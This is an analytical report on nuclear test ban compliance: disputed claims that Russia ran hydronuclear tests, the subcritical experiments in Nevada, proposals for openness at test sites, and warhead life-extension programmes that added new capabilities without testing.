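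The State Department (2025) says flatly that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and "is in violation" of the treaty banning such weapons. It has usually been more tentative about nuclear testing. Part of the reason is legal, since a moratorium is a political promise and Russia cannot violate it in the way it can violate a treaty in force. The caveat of 2020 suggests that the evidence was also thinner.

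### Russian complaints about Nevada

Russia's complaints about Nevada date from the 1990s, when the United States began subcritical experiments in tunnels designed for hydronuclear tests.

Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, responded to the new compliance report on 16 April 2020. He said Russia had taken no steps that deviated from its obligations under its moratorium and the CTBT, and alleged that the United States might be bringing the Nevada site to "high alert". Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, recalls press reports later that year of a debate inside the Trump administration, where some officials wanted to resume explosive tests to gain leverage in arms talks with Russia and China. Given that debate, Ryabkov's suspicion was not absurd, although the United States did not test.

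In February 2023 President Putin told parliament that some people in Washington were thinking about nuclear tests, and he ordered his government to be ready to test if the United States did. That autumn CNN published satellite images of new tunnels, roads and storage buildings at the American, Russian and Chinese sites. In October 2023 the Russian parliament voted to withdraw its ratification of the CTBT. The United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel that same month and again in May 2024. American officials said the explosions would help them detect low-yield nuclear tests abroad, but Russia and others questioned that account.

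Much of this American activity has an innocent explanation, because NNSA was digging tunnels for Scorpius and Zeus, its new instruments for subcritical experiments. Russia has mostly complained about preparations in Nevada, whereas the United States accuses Russia of having carried out tests.

### Have American experiments stayed subcritical?

The American laboratories say they have kept their experiments subcritical, and they publish photographs and descriptions of their equipment. No independent party has measured the radiation from an experiment. A secret series of supercritical tests is unlikely, because it would have to escape the notice of congressional auditors and many scientists with security clearances, but nobody has verified that none took place.

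The experiments planned for the new instruments will come fairly close to a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each fission causes at least one more on average. At greatest compression, each fission would cause about 0.95 further fissions. A burst of neutrons would start the reaction, and the researchers would measure how quickly it died away over roughly 100 billionths of a second. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who has worked on checking such experiments since the 1990s, took these figures from a Los Alamos presentation.

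Such a shot would produce about 10 billion fissions and release 0.3 joules, equal to 0.07 milligrams of TNT. This is about 25 million times less than the largest hydronuclear test under the American definition, but nearly 800 times the limit that Jones and von Hippel calculated in 1997 for subcritical shots with an ordinary neutron generator. An inspector who treated the 1997 figure as the legal limit would wrongly accuse the United States of a violation.

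The multiplication factor would have to be about 5 percent higher than planned for the plutonium to go critical. After nearly three decades of these experiments, the laboratories can presumably predict compression more accurately than that, but outsiders cannot check this.

Von Hippel does not believe the negotiators discussed subcritical experiments with an added burst of neutrons. Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's chief negotiator, later said that the CTBT allows explosive experiments only if they are "purely chemical". An experiment that deliberately starts a chain reaction, even one that dies out, hardly fits that description. Von Hippel's main objection, however, is about fairness. He says the United States is spending more than a billion dollars on data that Russia or China could get much more cheaply from hydronuclear tests. The American reading of the treaty therefore favours the country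 that can afford the best instruments, as China complained during the negotiations.

### From suspicion to the order of October 2025

Opponents of the treaty cited the suspicion that Russia was testing long before the US government endorsed that suspicion. Senator Richard Shelby raised Mikhailov's remarks at Senate hearings in October 1999. Paul Robinson, director of Sandia National Laboratories, warned senators that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. The Senate rejected the treaty that month. After the DIA's statements in 2019, von Hippel thought the statements might be a first step towards withdrawing the American signature, which a group of senators wanted.

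On 29 October 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis", citing other countries' testing programmes. Russia had just announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, so he may have meant tests of delivery systems. Vice President Vance then said that the arsenal sometimes needed testing to make sure it worked, and Defense Secretary Hegseth spoke of "resuming testing".

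Energy Secretary Wright described much more modest tests. "These are not nuclear explosions," he said, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). He called them "noncritical explosions" that would test "the other parts of a nuclear weapon". American laboratories were already doing such work. Schneider thinks Energy Department officials supplied Wright's words to weaken the president's order. That is possible, but Wright's account carried weight because his department would conduct any nuclear test.

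In early November Senator Tom Cotton, an ally of the administration and chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, made a stronger accusation. He said that CIA director John Ratcliffe and his team had confirmed supercritical tests by both Russia and China, and that these tests were "not historic" and formed part of both countries' modernisation programmes. His accusation came after the order it was supposed to justify. Seven months earlier, the State Department had reported no new problems. The two statements can be reconciled if the CIA meant tests from before 2024, the year the report covered, or if it had received new intelligence since. The public cannot tell which.

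#### Putin's reply

On 5 November 2025 Putin ordered officials to draft proposals for a possible return to testing. He promised "reciprocal measures" if the United States tested, and his spokesman said Russia remained committed to its moratorium. Chatham House's *Russia and the US put nuclear testing back on the table* (2025) reports that Putin cited uncertainty about American intentions.

Putin's order also had a practical side. Rusten writes that the United States, Russia and China all maintain programmes that would let them resume testing. Work at one country's test site gives the other two a reason to improve their own sites, whatever the first country intended.

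#### DiNanno and Yeaw in 2026

Thomas DiNanno made his accusation about Lop Nur on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, ending the last limits on American and Russian strategic weapons. ExchangeMonitor's *US intelligence* (2026) reported that he also said Russia had broken its moratorium by "conducting supercritical nuclear weapons tests", a much stronger claim than the "concerns" of 2024. He attributed the finding to an annual compliance report and did not elaborate.

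Christopher Yeaw repeated the charge against both countries on 17 February. Asked what "equal basis" meant, he ruled out huge atmospheric explosions like those of the Cold War, but RFE/RL reported him as saying that Washington would not adhere to strict zero yield. The following week, a senior State Department official in Geneva told reporters that people worried about American tests should worry more about "the basis that's already been set" by Russia and China, according to Space War.

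These statements matter more than the argument over the 2020 tremor. Since 1995, American governments had treated zero yield as their own rule, regardless of what they suspected other countries of doing. Yeaw made that rule conditional on rivals' behaviour, and judged their behaviour from evidence they cannot see or answer. If the United States took "equal basis" literally, it could run hydronuclear tests in the existing Nevada tunnels, which would probably take much less preparation than a full-scale test.

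DiNanno went further on 24 March, when he testified to a Senate committee that "the Russians and Chinese are testing at yield" and that this put the United States at "an intolerable disadvantage", the phrase Robinson had used in 1999. Robinson had described what would happen if other countries cheated, whereas DiNanno presented the cheating as a fact. In its report on the testimony, the Washington Times (2026) claimed that the United States was preparing to resume underground tests, but DiNanno said that officials were assessing the question and had not decided.

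### Where American preparations stand

The United States has not announced a decision to conduct an explosive nuclear test. Wright saw no need for one in May 2026, and the 2027 budget request contains no separate line for it.

American policy is nevertheless inconsistent. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes a May 2026 statement in which the United States joined Britain and France in calling for better detection of "tests of any yield", so that the nuclear powers keep to zero yield. Three months earlier, Yeaw had said the United States would not strictly keep to that standard itself.

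Russia treats an American test as a real possibility. On 24 September 2026, its foreign ministry complained of American statements about starting preparations for testing. In an interview that the state news site Vesti reported on 15 November, Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, though he thought responsible behaviour by the nuclear powers could prevent it. He said Russia would keep its moratorium but respond if the United States or another country tested. He also insisted that the United States does not and cannot have proof of secret Russian or Chinese tests.

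### Violations, different interpretations or a pretext?

One reason to believe the accusations against Russia is that the Biden administration repeated them in 2022, even though it opposed a return to testing and had little to gain from inventing Russian tests. The Russian remarks, especially Rykovanov's, also support the accusations. Russia had a motive too, because very small tests could help it develop new weapons. In 2002 the US National Academy of Sciences judged that Russia's experienced designers could develop a weapon with a 10-ton yield using only hydronuclear tests in the kilogram range.

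Schneider's argument from Russia's newer missile warheads is weaker. Russian press reports describe one that weighs about 100 kg and yields about 100 kilotons. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, puts the best Soviet designs at 110–130 kg and 50–75 kilotons, and thinks Russia could have made the improvement without testing. Schneider says it could not, but even if he is right, a test with a yield of a few kilograms would not have been enough. He quotes Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, as saying that yields of one to ten kilotons would adequately test most new designs. There is even less public evidence that Russia has secretly carried out tests that large.

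Different interpretations of what counts as a nuclear explosion could explain much of the Russian record. In its 2019 report, the State Department admitted that American efforts "did not produce a documented agreement" among the nuclear powers on the definition. Mikhailov evidently hoped to use this lack of agreement. Ryabkov's 2020 denial would also fit, because he denied breaking Russia's obligations but did not say what experiments Russia had run.

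However, this is a poor defence of tests after 1996. Russia had publicly accepted a ban without thresholds, and Berdennikov's "purely chemical" rule is stricter than the American one. A hydronuclear test would have violated the ban as Russia's own negotiator interpreted it. Russian laboratories may have worked to a private definition that their diplomats never defended in public. Other governments could not have known about such a definition or agreed to it.

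Politics best explains when the accusations were made and how forcefully. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 2020 that the Trump administration was using compliance reports to justify leaving treaties. The same suspicions led to only a sentence in a report under Biden but an order to test under Trump, although the published evidence about Russia had barely changed. Russia also used the dispute, citing American conduct when it withdrew its ratification and when it began drafting plans for tests. But a politically useful accusation can still be true, so these motives are weak evidence about what happened at Novaya Zemlya.

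The available evidence suggests that Russia very likely conducted hydronuclear tests just before it signed the treaty, and more likely than not conducted some afterwards, with yields too small for outsiders to detect. The claim that it is still testing rests on statements by American officials who have also argued for fewer limits on US testing. As the Arms Control Association pointed out in October 2026, nobody has independently confirmed the claim.

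Even if the charge is true, it would not by itself justify similar tests by the United States. Jill Hruby, the former head of NNSA, says very low-yield tests would provide some additional information but are not needed for stockpile stewardship. The United States would gain little from matching such tests, and it would abandon the standard it uses to judge Russia's tests.

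## What openness about test-site experiments has been offered, tried and refused?

The United States usually announces its subcritical experiments, and it has shown diplomats, journalists and arms control campaigners the tunnels where it carries them out. In 2023 it offered to let other countries bring radiation detectors if they opened their own sites in return, but neither Russia nor China accepted. As far as the public record shows, no nuclear power has let outsiders measure the radiation from an explosive experiment on plutonium since the CTBT opened for signature.

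The table starts with the least revealing measure.

| Measure | What outsiders could learn about a plutonium experiment | How far governments have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | That it took place, if the host is truthful | Usual in the United States, irregular in Russia |
| Invited visit | What the tunnels and equipment look like between shots | Many visits to Nevada, and ten by American scientists to Lop Nur |
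| Published data | Whatever the host releases | The United States publishes data on chemical explosions |
| Visitors' own instruments | Whether there was a nuclear yield above about a gram of TNT | Used on large nuclear tests in 1988, offered for subcritical experiments in 2023 |
| International inspection | Possibly as much, if inspectors can reach the debris | Unavailable until the treaty enters into force |

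### Announcements and published data

NNSA normally reports a subcritical experiment within days. It conducted Pollux on 5 December 2012 and put out a press release the next day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It announced its May 2024 experiment after two days (NNSA, 2024), but gave the next one, Nob Hill, much less publicity.

The agency also discusses its plans. Hinderstein (2023, *Remarks by NNSA Deputy Administrator for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Corey Hinderstein*) told a CTBTO conference to expect two subcritical experiments in the fiscal year ending in September 2024, but only one took place. Foreign analysts who compare such plans with activity at the site will therefore find mismatches with innocent causes.

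NNSA gives more notice of large chemical explosions in Nevada. It tells the CTBTO beforehand, so that the organisation can make sure the relevant monitoring stations are working, and publishes the results later. In 2021, for example, it published a report with data from experiments in 2018 and 2019. Seismologists abroad can compare NNSA's account of these explosions with their own recordings, which they can't do for a subcritical experiment.

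Russian disclosures have been less regular. Around 2000, officials and weapon designers acknowledged explosive experiments at Novaya Zemlya, but their remarks were too vague to show what had happened. China has disclosed even less.

### Visits to Nevada

In 2016 and 2017 the United States let the CTBTO train future inspectors at the Nevada site. Hinderstein says 41 trainees and staff from 32 countries came in 2016, and people from 39 countries came in 2017. They practised visual observation and collecting radioactive samples, but they were not there to check on the American programme.

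Lassina Zerbo, who then ran the CTBTO, visited with a group of diplomats in October 2016. His successor, Robert Floyd, went down to the zero room in April 2023.

That November, NNSA invited 13 experts from outside government to visit (NNSA, 2023). Kimball (2024), who was one of them, described the visit in *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*. NNSA showed the group the yard where it stores equipment in case a president orders a nuclear test. Kimball saw weather-worn gear, large spools of cable and no sign of recent work. The big cranes that once lowered instruments into the test shafts were gone. Several visitors thought a full-scale test with proper instruments would take at least three years to prepare, and that foreign governments would easily notice the preparations.

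The group spent nearly two hours in the underground laboratory, saw its X-ray machine and walked over the metal seals that cover the boreholes of early experiments. The visit was good evidence that the United States was not about to resume full-scale testing, but much weaker evidence about very small tests, because a seal looks the same whether or not the plutonium beneath it went supercritical.

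Journalists face the same limit. Brumfiel (2025), reporting for NPR, saw the three-foot vessel for Nob Hill a few months before the planned shot. The test director, Tim Beller, said, "Whatever rules they set, I ensure they happen here in Nevada." He may well do so, but visitors have to take his word for it.

Some American overseers also say they lack access. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's*, reports that the chair of a federal safety board complained to Congress in the summer of 2026 that the board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. The dispute is about safety, not the treaty, but confidence that American experiments stay subcritical depends partly on cleared overseers, so limiting their access weakens it.

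### Joint measurements in 1988 and contacts in the 1990s

The United States and the Soviet Union went much further in 1988, when each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet test near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Visiting teams brought their own equipment. The main American method used a cable in a hole near the device. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield.

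The method suits explosions of around 100 kilotons and would be useless for a subcritical experiment. The politics are more relevant, because joint measurement helped to make ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 possible. Neither country had yet ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet yields well enough. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

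Scientists from the weapons laboratories also began visiting one another. Los Alamos physicists went to Lop Nur ten times between 1990 and 2001, according to von Hippel. A Chinese delegation was supposed to visit the Nevada site in return, but after it reached the United States, the Department of Energy vetoed the trip and briefed the visitors at Livermore instead. Von Hippel says China has since shown no interest in such openness unless the United States goes first.

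Some Chinese scientists had been curious about checking subcritical experiments. Jones and von Hippel credit Li Bin, a physicist at a Beijing institute involved in nuclear weapons research, with prompting their own interest. When Jones and von Hippel published their proposal for radiation detectors in 1997, the Department of Energy had not agreed to give other countries any physical data showing that its experiments were subcritical.

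### The American offer of 2023

Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, went well beyond that position at the CTBTO's conference in Vienna on 19 June 2023. She said the United States was open to "reciprocal observation with radiation detection equipment at each other's subcritical experiments" (Hruby 2023, *The CTBT*). The aim would be to confirm that each experiment complied with the treaty.

Hruby also made several smaller suggestions. Foreign observers could take part in research on how to monitor the experiments, and NNSA might stream the experiments live or release video afterwards. In the long term, observers might watch from a control room and track the containers holding the detectors to prevent tampering. She said she looked forward to working with Russia and China on such measures.

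Hruby explained her motives in *Managing an Arsenal Without Nuclear Testing*, an interview with Kimball and Giacomo (2023), two members of the Arms Control Association. Russia had been suggesting that the United States was preparing to test. NNSA was in fact digging tunnels for new instruments, and Hruby conceded that it was "not a completely unreasonable thing" to be suspicious of mining at a former test site. She wanted to remove the suspicion by explaining the work, and then decided to offer more than an explanation.

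The replies disappointed Hruby. Other governments, including Russia's, in effect told the United States to offer more, rather than welcoming the idea. She said it felt "more like a challenge than like a discussion". Her agency had done enough work to believe the measurements were feasible, but it did not want to write a detailed plan until others showed interest, and they apparently wanted to see a plan first. She also lacked the authority to go further without agreement from the White House and Congress.

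Campaigners were more welcoming. Reaching Critical Will's September 2023 *Civil society statement to the 13th Article XIV conference* urged every country with an active test site to join the technical discussion. Kimball wrote in early 2024 that "such a dialogue has not begun."

This openness apparently still had not begun two years later. In February 2026 Rusten recommended that the United States, Russia and China start being open at their test sites, and cited Hruby's speech as the work of a former official. The American laboratories had explored technical methods that might be used in the Nevada tunnels, but there was no agreement to use them. That same month Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said the United States would not keep strictly to zero yield. An offer to prove that American experiments are subcritical makes little sense if the government no longer promises to keep them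 subcritical.

### Proposals from outside government

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Fichtlscherer, two physicists already working on the problem, were among the experts who toured the tunnels in November 2023. In *New confidence-building measures can reduce tensions around subcritical tests*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024, they argued that accusations about very small tests could escalate into a return to full-scale testing, and that openness could calm suspicions and strengthen the treaty before it enters into force.

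Inspectors could record an experiment's gamma rays at the site as it happens, or come weeks or months later and measure the debris. *Real-time Verification of Very Low-yield Tests With Prompt Gamma-rays Spectrometry* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Fichtlscherer, 2024) covers the first method. The idea builds on *Onsite Verification Of The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban At Very Low Yields* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel, 2021).

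A later visit is easier for the host to accept, because no foreigner has to be nearby while the experiment runs. But the inspectors must then be sure they are measuring the right vessel. The 2024 article cites research on two ways to recognise an object again: a tag made of reflective particles, and the natural surface pattern of steel, which works like a fingerprint.

In December 2025 the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* called for technical talks among the five recognised nuclear powers to develop standard neutron monitors. The five would use the monitors voluntarily before the treaty enters into force, with help from independent scientists, the CTBTO or both. The same paper points out that France no longer carries out weapons work at its former test site, so the countries that most need to agree are the United States, Russia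 and China. Rusten addresses her recommendation to those three. She also proposes private talks between diplomats, experts and laboratories about how each country interprets its own moratorium, which would require no access to test sites. Such talks could be worth having even if nobody ever installs a detector, because Russian laboratories may have worked to a looser definition than their diplomats.

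NTI, an American non-profit concerned with nuclear risks, suggests that a small group of technically advanced countries run field trials of better monitoring equipment. They could start without Russia or China. The trials would help detect explosions large enough to notice from a distance, but not those that can be identified only with an instrument in the tunnel.

### Inspection by the CTBTO

Once in force, the treaty would give the CTBTO a legal right to inspect sites within a country. Floyd (2024), in *Statement From CTBTO Executive Secretary Dr Robert Floyd*, told the UN Security Council that an on-site inspection confirms "beyond any doubt" whether an explosion was nuclear. That may be nearly true of a test of many tons, which leaves a cavity and radioactive gas, but it is too strong a claim for an explosion of a few grams in a sealed vessel. In September 2025 de Troullioud de Lanversin,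 Fichtlscherer and colleagues told a CTBTO conference that no established inspection procedure could verify the zero-yield standard for very small tests. With the treaty in force, governments would still have to agree on what inspectors could measure.

### Why governments refuse

**Ratification.** In 2020 von Hippel reported that Russia would allow no access to Novaya Zemlya until the United States ratified the treaty, as Russia had done. This condition had some logic, because a treaty in force would bring inspections under common rules, and the United States was seeking access without accepting the obligations. But Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023, so to meet the condition the United States would now have to take a step that Russia has reversed. The 1988 measurements also show that two countries can cooperate before they ratify.

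Hruby oversimplified in arguing that detectors would reveal nothing sensitive because the experiments use "just material samples" and not weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the experiments use plutonium in "weapons-relevant quantities" and provide data for evaluating new weapon designs.

In Kimball's account of the Nevada visit, Marvin Adams of NNSA told the visitors that the most reliable proof that an experiment was subcritical would be a very rapid fall in the neutrons and gamma rays coming from it. Measuring this fall would test criticality directly, which analysing debris cannot do. But the laboratories are building Zeus to make the same measurement for their own research, so they may not want to share the results. A device that showed only whether the radiation was growing or dying away would reveal less, but both sides would have to trust it.

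A country with poorer equipment than the United States would give up more by submitting to the same check, especially if its laboratories rely on slightly supercritical shots. American openness may make the gap more obvious by showing rivals what they lack. American experiments have also been infrequent. Kimball reports that each takes about five years from planning to firing, and the United States carried out none between September 2021 and May 2024. Observers would therefore have had nothing to measure for almost a year after Hruby's speech. She expected about three experiments a year by the end of the decade, which would make an exchange more practical.

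Observer visits could give false reassurance, because a host could invite observers to its legal experiments and carry out illegal ones after they left. A visit would prove only that one experiment was subcritical, but the host could present it as proof that all its experiments were legal. TASS has already used weaker evidence this way, citing the CTBTO's commission in Russia's defence. Measuring debris could reduce the problem if the host kept every used vessel under seal and let inspectors choose which to examine. That would require a complete list of vessels, which no government has offered.

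### Did American announcements reduce suspicion?

The best test of openness came on 18 October 2023, when NNSA notified the CTBTO in advance and then set off 16 tons of chemical explosive in a Nevada tunnel. The monitoring stations recorded a very small man-made explosion. By bad luck, the Russian parliament voted the same day to withdraw Russia's ratification of the test ban treaty.

Two days later the deputy speaker of Russia's upper house called for an international assessment of whether the explosion had complied with the treaty. But Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that if the explosion was chemical, which Russia was still checking, it broke neither the American moratorium nor the treaty. Ten days earlier he had suggested that the United States might be preparing its test site. Rusten says Russian questions about Nevada continued, but the announcement gave Ryabkov grounds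 for accepting an innocent explanation.

The announcement of the Nevada explosion of 30 September 2026 was less conciliatory. NNSA used it to repeat the charge against China, and Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, relayed the charge for Reuters. Announcing an experiment while accusing another country of cheating is unlikely to reassure that country. Russian state media, however, reacted calmly. Three weeks later a Chinese-language sister service of RIA Novosti repeated the American explanation, added that the explosion had taken place 300 metres underground, and accused nobody, though it could easily have criticised the United States. One news item is weak evidence of what the Russian government believes.

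Disclosure has caused more trouble when outsiders could not check it. The Russian remarks from around 2000 became the main public evidence for the charge that Russia had run hydronuclear tests. A Russian official might reasonably conclude that saying nothing would have been safer. But silence also counts against a country. In its 2024 compliance report, which Schneider quotes, the State Department cited Russia's and China's "lack of transparency" about their testing activities as a reason for concern.

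American announcements of subcritical experiments have done less good than notices of chemical explosions because they give only a date and an assurance, with nothing to verify. The United States could change this on its own by letting the CTBTO put a detector beside one of its subcritical experiments. Hruby resisted going that far because she thought the benefit would come "if we all do it, not just if one of us does it". A single American measurement would reveal nothing about Novaya Zemlya or Lop Nur, but it would meet China's demand that the United States go first, and it would show whether the method works in a real tunnel when the host is worried about its secrets.

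## Has maintenance produced weapons with new capabilities?

Yes, American maintenance programmes have produced a guided version of an old gravity bomb, a submarine warhead far better at destroying missile silos, and a low-yield variant of the same warhead, all without nuclear tests. Most of the improvement came from new parts around the nuclear explosive, and a test ban does not restrict those parts. The ban probably restricted the design of the explosive itself, but so did Congress and the end of the Cold War.

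### The limits in the treaty and in American policy

The preamble to the CTBT refers to "constraining the development and qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons, but Article I forbids only nuclear explosions. A state may redesign a warhead, change its yield or put it on a better missile, provided it never detonates it. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, acknowledges that a state under the treaty can continue "maintaining or even expanding" its nuclear capabilities by other means.

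Tighter limits have had to come from national policy. In 1993 Congress barred research on warheads with yields below 5 kilotons, but it lifted the ban in 2003. President Obama set a broader rule in his 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy. The Arms Control Association's *Obama's NPR* quotes its promise that the United States "will not develop new nuclear warheads". Under the review, life extension programmes, which refurbish existing warhead types to serve for decades longer, would use only nuclear components based on previously tested designs and would not support new military missions or provide new military capabilities.

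The review did not clearly define what counted as a new weapon. A month later the U.S. Department of Energy (2010) told Congress that it did not expect to develop new weapons "to enhance military capabilities", but that life extensions would improve the stockpile's "safety, security, and effectiveness". A more effective weapon is hard to distinguish from one with a new capability, so the rule was open to dispute from the start.

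Little US restraint on new warheads survives beyond the testing moratorium and, for particular warheads, a promise to build on tested designs. The first Trump administration ordered a new low-yield warhead in 2018, and President Biden kept it. The head of NNSA, Williams (2026), told Congress in April that the agency would concentrate on production, and by September he was calling the W93, a submarine warhead now in development, a "critical new weapon".

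| Weapon | First produced | Nuclear explosive | Main change around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| W76-1 submarine warhead | 2008 | Refurbished | New fuze |
| W76-2 submarine warhead | 2019 | Only the first stage produces the yield | None of importance |
| B61-12 bomb | 2021 | Modified from the older B61-4 | Guided tail kit |
| B61-13 bomb | 2025 | Modified from the older B61-7 | Guided tail kit |
| W87-1 land-based missile warhead | Planned for 2033 | Newly made, with a tested type of primary | New reentry vehicle |
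| W93 submarine warhead | Planned for 2034–2036 | Based on deployed and tested designs | New reentry body |

### The guided bombs

The B61 family of bombs dates from the 1960s. GAO found that by the time planning for the B61-12 began, key components needed replacing because they were nearing the end of their service life. It also found that, as well as replacing the parts, planners were considering untried design options, and the breadth of their study delayed it by a year.

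The chosen design, the B61-12, has a steerable tail where older versions had a parachute. NNSA finished production in 2024, at a cost of more than $8 billion. Because the B61-12 was to replace several variants, some much more powerful, officials described the tail kit as a way to keep old capabilities with a smaller explosion.

The arithmetic partly supports them. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure is proportional to the cube root of the yield. Published estimates put the maximum yield at about 50 kilotons for the B61-12 and 360 kilotons for the B61-7. The ratio is 7.2, and its cube root is about 1.9. The B61-12 can therefore do the same damage to a buried or hardened target if it lands roughly half as far away.

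Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, arguing that a president might find it easier to use a bomb that can destroy the target with a seventh of the yield and much less fallout. They also point out that some of the American bombs in Europe were B61-4s, which had about the same maximum yield as the B61-12. Compared with those bombs, the B61-12's guidance was an improvement that did not make up for any loss of yield.

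The B61-13 makes the official explanation harder to defend. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, report that it uses a modified version of the B61-7's nuclear package, so it combines the guidance with a high yield. The Pentagon intends it for "certain harder and large-area military targets". David Hoagland, then acting head of NNSA's weapons programmes, called it "an intermediate answer" to the problem of deeply buried targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype*. The programme is nearly over. NNSA (2026) announced in September that its Tennessee plant had finished the last sealed assemblies for the bomb seven months early.

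### A new fuze for the W76

The W76 is the most numerous warhead in the American arsenal. Its life extension was meant to keep it in service until 2040 or later, and NNSA planned to finish the last of an estimated 1,600 refurbished warheads by 2019. The refurbished warhead's explosion is no larger than the original's and may be slightly smaller. The controversy is over the fuze, which controls when the warhead detonates.

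To destroy a silo, a warhead has to explode close above it. The old fuze detonated the warhead at a height set before launch. A warhead flying slightly too far would pass over the silo before falling to that height, and would explode too far beyond the silo to destroy it. The new fuze can change the height during flight, so a warhead that is going to overshoot explodes sooner, while it is still close enough to destroy the silo. More warheads can therefore destroy their targets, even though the missile is no more accurate.

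*How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) estimated that this and related technology had roughly tripled the killing power of the existing US ballistic missile force. A companion article, *Warhead "Super-Fuze" Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* (Kristensen, 2017), stated that all US submarine warheads could now destroy hardened targets, up from about 20 percent a decade earlier. The exact increase in killing power is uncertain because it depends on the accuracy of the missile and the strength of Russian silos, which both governments keep secret.

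There is much less doubt that the new fuze increased the warhead's capability, because the Navy itself had described the benefit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze* quotes Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's missile programme in the late 1990s. He said that with the old fuze the warhead could threaten only "urban industrial targets", and that a new one would let it meet the missile's original requirement against hard targets. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) reported that Pentagon budget papers for 2016 also credited the fuze with adding "an efficient hard target kill capability".

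NNSA told the magazine that it stood by its statement that the life extension "does not provide new military capabilities". British ministers said something similar about their own Trident warheads, which received the same fuze. Defence Secretary Des Browne said it was "not an upgrading of the system".

The denial is defensible if "capability" means explosive power. But Obama's rule covered the whole life extension, and a warhead that can destroy silos it would have missed before has gained a capability in any ordinary sense. A better defence for NNSA was that the plan predated the rule. The Energy Department was already describing the new fuze in 1997, and the Navy expected its first refurbished warheads in 2007.

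In August 2026, NNSA and the Navy completed the first W76 in an improved reentry body, the cone that protects the warhead on its way down, according to *NNSA, Navy Complete First W76 Mk4B Production Unit* (Jamison 2026). Kristensen and colleagues explain that the reentry body's new nose tip should make the flight more consistent and the warhead more accurate.

### The low-yield W76-2

The W76-2 changed the nuclear explosion itself. It uses only the primary, the first of the warhead's two stages, and yields about 8 kilotons instead of 90. The Trump administration wanted this warhead because it feared Russia might use a small nuclear weapon in a regional war, expecting that the United States could respond only with much larger ones.

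NNSA asked for just $65 million in the first year of the W76-2 programme. It delivered a small number of the warheads to the Navy in fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it made no more than 25. They believe each submarine carries one or two missiles armed with the W76-2, alongside missiles with warheads of 90 or 455 kilotons. Critics object that Russian radar operators could not tell which kind of missile was coming and might assume it carried the larger warheads. Biden's 2022 review nevertheless accepted that the W76-2 "provides an important means to deter limited nuclear use".

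In this case nobody disputed that the capability was new. Delivery came about two years after the decision. The change was technically easy because it removed something from a tested design. The primary has to work before the second stage can, so designers already knew a great deal about how the primary behaves.

### From the cancelled replacement warhead to the W93

The Reliable Replacement Warhead, which Congress began funding in 2004, would have gone much further. Its supporters argued that each refurbishment makes a warhead slightly less like the version that passed its tests. They wanted a new design with wider margins for error that would also be safer and easier to manufacture. The Bush administration also argued that the program would revive the weapons factories and allow a smaller stockpile. In March 2007 officials chose Livermore's design over one from Los Alamos, mainly because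 they were more confident of certifying it without a nuclear test.

Opponents of the Reliable Replacement Warhead considered it a new warhead under another name and feared that it would eventually need a test. JASON reviewed the design in 2007 and found that certification was not yet assured. Congress withheld most of the programme's funding starting at the end of that year, and Obama ended the programme in 2009.

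Two other JASON reviews had weakened the case for it. The 2006 review found that the plutonium in most types of primary would last at least a century, and that the laboratories had clear ways to deal with the exceptions. The 2009 review concluded that the kind of refurbishment already in use could extend warhead lifetimes for decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence". It found no evidence that accumulated changes had increased the risk to certification, though it noted that some proposed safety features would require different nuclear components.

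JASON has since become more concerned. In 2019 it told NNSA that research on ageing plutonium had not been given enough priority, and urged it to restart pit production as quickly as possible. In *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail*, Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2021) shared the worry about warheads gradually changing from the form that was tested. They also saw a conflict of interest in having the laboratories certify their own designs, but still concluded that the stockpile did not need nuclear tests.

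The W87-1 revives part of the replacement idea. It will replace the older W78, with a pit like that of the existing W87 and what the Energy Department calls a "well-tested" primary design. NNSA expects it to cost about $16 billion, excluding pit production, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. The explosive around the pit is much less likely to go off in an accident. This safety gain comes from a choice to change the design, and JASON's 2006 finding suggests that ageing alone did not yet require new plutonium pits.

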